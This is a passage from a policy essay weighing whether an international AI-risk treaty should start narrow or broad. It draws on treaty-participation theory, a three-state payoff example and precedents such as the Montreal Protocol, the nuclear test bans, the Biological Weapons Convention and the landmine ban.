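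If each cut is instead worth only 0.11 to every country, a treaty needs 91 members before its members gain from it, because 91 × 0.11 is just over 10. Nearly every country has to join, but each gains only 1 even if all 100 do, so membership is widest when countries have the least to gain.

In *Consensus Treaties*, Barrett relaxes the usual assumption about how rational countries are and finds that they often do better with a mild treaty that everyone joins than with a demanding one that only a few join. For AI, the best number of members depends on what the treaty requires. The United States and China could cover most frontier training alone, but they would need help from many other countries to control stolen or published models.

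In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (2013), Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues used data on more than 200 global environmental treaties to test whether more demanding treaties attract fewer members. Treaties with more specific obligations had fewer members, but monitoring and enforcement provisions made no significant difference. Treaties that offered financial or technical assistance had substantially more members, and those with procedures for settling disputes also had more.

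These results suggest that the Compact could include compliance checks without driving most countries away. It could also attract members by helping to pay for testing laboratories. But the study covers only treaties that governments managed to negotiate, and none of them required a government to let a military rival inspect its most valuable computers.

A treaty can also set different obligations for different countries. Bernauer and colleagues cite a formal model by Gilligan (2004) in which the trade-off between membership and depth appears only if every member must adopt the same policy. The Compact could require the United States and China to test frontier models but require Ghana only to report incidents.

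A weak treaty can still fail after everyone has agreed to it. Bernauer and colleagues quote Downs and colleagues on a plan to protect the Mediterranean. Governments reached consensus by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping and any means of enforcing the few remaining targets, and pollution then increased.

### Three states and three clauses

Three hypothetical states, A, B and C, are negotiating over extreme-risk testing, social and rights rules, and access to technology. Testing is worth +4 to A, +3 to B and −1 to C. Rights rules are worth −5 to A, +1 to B and nothing to C. Access is worth −1 to A, nothing to B and +3 to C. Each state signs only if its total is positive.

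| Treaty | A | B | C | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | +4 | +3 | −1 | A and B |
| Testing and rights | −1 | +4 | −1 | B |
| Testing and access | +3 | +3 | +2 | A, B and C |
| All three | −2 | +4 | +2 | B and C |

The two-clause treaties are equally broad, but one attracts a single state and the other attracts all three. Which clauses a treaty contains therefore affects membership more than how many it has, so an argument against adding rules on rights does not apply to adding access to technology.

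The example leaves out how much each state values the others' membership. A will sign the treaty on testing and access, but it would get one point more from testing alone. A has a reason to offer access only if C's membership is worth more than one point to it, for instance because criminals could otherwise run stolen models in C. Whether a testing treaty between A and B later grew to include C would depend on the same comparison.

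### Five cases

The ICT4Peace notice names humanitarian law, arms control, protection of the ozone layer and the landmine ban as possible models for the Compact. The table covers three of these, splits arms control into nuclear and biological weapons, and adds GCSP's example of aviation.

| Subject | Early agreement | Main duty | Membership | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Vienna Convention, 1985; Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Cut or freeze the use of eight chemicals | Universal | Now covers nearly 100 chemicals |
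| Nuclear tests | Partial ban, 1963 | No tests in the air, in space or under water | France and China stayed out | A full ban of 1996 is still not in force |
| Nuclear proliferation | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | No new nuclear-armed states; inspections | About 190 states; India, Israel and Pakistan never joined | Stronger inspections, but disarmament unfinished |
| Biological weapons | Convention, 1972 | No development, production or stockpiling | Nearly 190 states | Still no inspections |
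| Landmines | Convention, 1997 | No use, production, stockpiling or transfer | About 160 states; the United States, China and Russia stayed out | Five European members left in 2025 and 2026 |
| Civil aviation | Paris Convention, 1919; Chicago Convention, 1944 | Common rules on aircraft, crews and flight | 193 states | Broad from the start; technical standards multiplied |

The ozone treaties fit the claim best. In the Vienna Convention, governments agreed to little more than cooperating on research. Thirty months later, in the Montreal Protocol, industrial countries agreed to halve their use of five CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, and to freeze their use of three chemicals found in fire extinguishers. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* has the same structure, a general convention with specific protocols.

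Members could not trade the listed chemicals with countries that stayed out, and developing countries had ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the members agreed to phase out CFCs completely and created a fund to help poorer countries. The treaty was also easier to strengthen because members could tighten the limits on listed chemicals by a vote that bound everyone, whereas adding a new chemical required an amendment that each country had to ratify.

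The Compact could copy this distinction, with votes to change the compute threshold and ratification by every state for any new danger.

In 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol went beyond ozone and agreed to cut HFCs, gases that do little harm to the ozone layer but warm the climate. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, had recommended addressing climate change through separate but linked agreements on individual gases. The HFC deal suggests that a successful narrow treaty can take on a manageable part of a larger problem.

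However, the conditions were unusually good. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and they could develop substitutes to sell instead. A company told not to release a frontier model has no equally profitable substitute.

**Nuclear weapons.** Governments first tried a broad approach to nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. According to research reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

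Between 1958 and 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators tried to ban all nuclear tests but could not agree on inspections. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered at most three. That summer they agreed in less than two weeks on a ban that left out underground tests, the only kind that would have required inspectors. The treaty covered only what each side could check for itself, and that would also be a sensible way to choose the first duties in an AI agreement.

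The 1963 Partial Test Ban reduced radioactive fallout but did not stop testing, which continued underground. About three-quarters of the world's more than 2,000 nuclear tests took place underground, most of them after the ban. The comprehensive ban of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and several, including the United States and China, have not.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty did more to limit the spread of weapons. Finke notes that its members accepted an unprecedented degree of international inspection. After inspectors discovered in 1991 that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme, governments negotiated a stronger inspection agreement, which the International Atomic Energy Agency approved in 1997. The checks became more demanding without any change in the treaty's subject.

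**Biological weapons.** Diplomats originally discussed biological and chemical weapons together. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first because they looked easier to ban, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. It has no inspection system. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official copies, secretly employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons while it was a member.

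Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent more than six years negotiating an inspection protocol, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. This left the convention without a way to verify compliance. Governments had postponed chemical weapons, the harder subject, which got a separate treaty in 1993, 21 years after the biological one. The chemical treaty was much better, with an inspectorate of its own.

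The Biological Weapons Convention is the most worrying precedent for the Compact. Biological weapons are a clear, narrow danger that almost every government condemns, which is how the Compact's sponsors describe extreme AI risks. That consensus was enough to produce a nearly universal treaty, but in more than fifty years governments have not agreed to add inspections.

**Landmines.** Supporters of a landmine ban were frustrated that any government could block a decision in the existing negotiations, so they left and wrote their own treaty in 1997. The United States asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula, failed to get it and stayed out. Members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade has almost disappeared. Many of the same governments and campaigners later negotiated a ban on cluster munitions in 2008.

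The mine ban has been weakest where members face a powerful country that has not joined. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew after Russia used mines extensively in Ukraine. An AI agreement without the United States or China could similarly be useful for years and then lose the members that felt most threatened. It would also protect its members less than the mine ban does, because AI dangers cross borders, while a country that clears its minefields is safer whatever its neighbours do.

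International regulation of civil aviation started fairly broad, although GCSP cites it as a regime that began with narrow risk reduction. The Paris Convention of 1919, written when commercial flying had barely begun, already covered sovereignty over airspace, the registration and airworthiness of aircraft, pilots' licences and rules of flight. The Chicago Convention of 1944 replaced it with an even more comprehensive system.

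The Chicago Convention covered safety broadly but left most commercial rights to agreements between pairs of countries. In the negotiations, the United States wanted airlines to compete freely for routes, while Britain wanted an international authority to allocate them.

Breadth was possible because the technical rules gave countries little reason to cheat. An airline that ignored the agreed radio signals would mainly endanger its own passengers. Koremenos and colleagues note that agreements on technical standards often have no enforcement problem for this reason. Common formats for AI test results would probably be just as easy to agree on, but a rule that delayed a profitable model for six months would be harder.

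### The other precedents

Disease surveillance is a better example for GCSP. The international rules of 1951 covered six diseases, and by the 1980s only three remained. After the SARS epidemic of 2003 showed that a list of old diseases was no protection against a new one, a 2005 revision extended the rules to any event that might become an international health emergency.

Nuclear safety treaties also started narrow and expanded. Five months after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, governments adopted a convention on early notice of nuclear accidents, and in 1994 they adopted one on the safety of nuclear power plants. Humanitarian law also expanded, but much more slowly. The first Geneva Convention, adopted in 1864, had ten articles on wounded soldiers, and governments did not adopt a separate convention to protect civilians until 1949.

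In all three fields, the rules widened after many people had died. This is awkward for the Strategic Foresight Group, whose launch event was about acting "before a major crisis compels action". Ozone is the more useful precedent, because governments agreed to cuts before most of the predicted harm occurred.

Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, point to nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that governments have managed before. Both examples support the claim that international rules are possible. They give less support to either starting narrow or starting comprehensive, since the nuclear talks began with a comprehensive plan and the disease rules began with a short list of diseases. The cybercrime and ocean treaties that Greminger cites are too recent to show whether such agreements grow.

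### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Critics of the comparison point out that nuclear weapons are one kind of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private organisations develop much of it, experts disagree about its risks, and nobody knows how quickly it will advance.

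Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ. If a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI, we can learn from finding out why. The history also shows that a new danger can briefly make radical proposals respectable, as it did between 1944 and 1951. These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but not to expect the same treaty to work for AI. According to Founding Fuel, the Compact's sponsors use their comparison with the Manhattan Project to make a point about decisions under uncertainty, not to suggest that the technologies are alike.

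Private ownership is probably the least serious of the differences. Governments used the Montreal Protocol to regulate chemical companies and the Chicago Convention to regulate airlines. But AI companies know much more than most governments about what their products can do.

Speed is a bigger problem. The failed talks on biological inspections lasted more than six years. If the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, it would double 10 to 18 times in six years. By the end of talks that long, AI systems would no longer resemble those that existed at the start, so the treaty would need a way to update its rules without new ratifications.

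The most important difference between AI and the subjects of past treaties is that models are easy to copy. The atmosphere slowly recovers once factories stop making CFCs, and inspectors can watch a country destroy its landmines. But a published model does not decay, and nobody can prove that the last copy is gone. Large training runs resemble nuclear facilities in that both are hard to hide. Copied models are more like pathogens, which someone can reproduce in a small laboratory, and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors.

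Nuclear safety is another cautionary example. Hatz describes research by Ding (2024) on how the United States shared nuclear safety methods with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing the more complex methods required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. American and Chinese AI laboratories could exchange a list of tests fairly easily, but explaining how to secure a frontier model might require revealing how it works.

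### Whether a narrow agreement blocks a wider one

History offers some evidence, but no clear proof, that governments would lose interest in wider rules after signing a narrow treaty.

The test ban is the best evidence that a narrow treaty can weaken the pressure for a broader one. Once the public no longer feared fallout, governments had less reason to end testing altogether, and they took another 33 years to agree on a full ban. But talks on a full ban had already failed by the summer of 1963, so the alternative to the partial treaty may have been no treaty at all.

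By contrast, the biological weapons ban did not prevent a stronger treaty on chemical weapons, and the landmine campaign made a cluster munitions ban easier to organise. Koremenos and colleagues also describe how rich countries moved disputes over patents and copyright from a specialised UN agency to the World Trade Organization, which had better means of enforcement. If the Compact had strong enforcement, governments might try to bring other AI disputes into it. Supporters of broad rules would welcome this, but it would alarm governments that had signed because the Compact was narrow.

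Governments have tried to ensure that a narrow treaty leads to further agreements by including a promise of more talks. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promised to keep negotiating on chemical weapons, and did so. The nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, and 58 years later they still have thousands of warheads. Neither promise had a deadline or a penalty. A country in C's position, which wants access to technology, would have good reason to ask for a deadline and a penalty.
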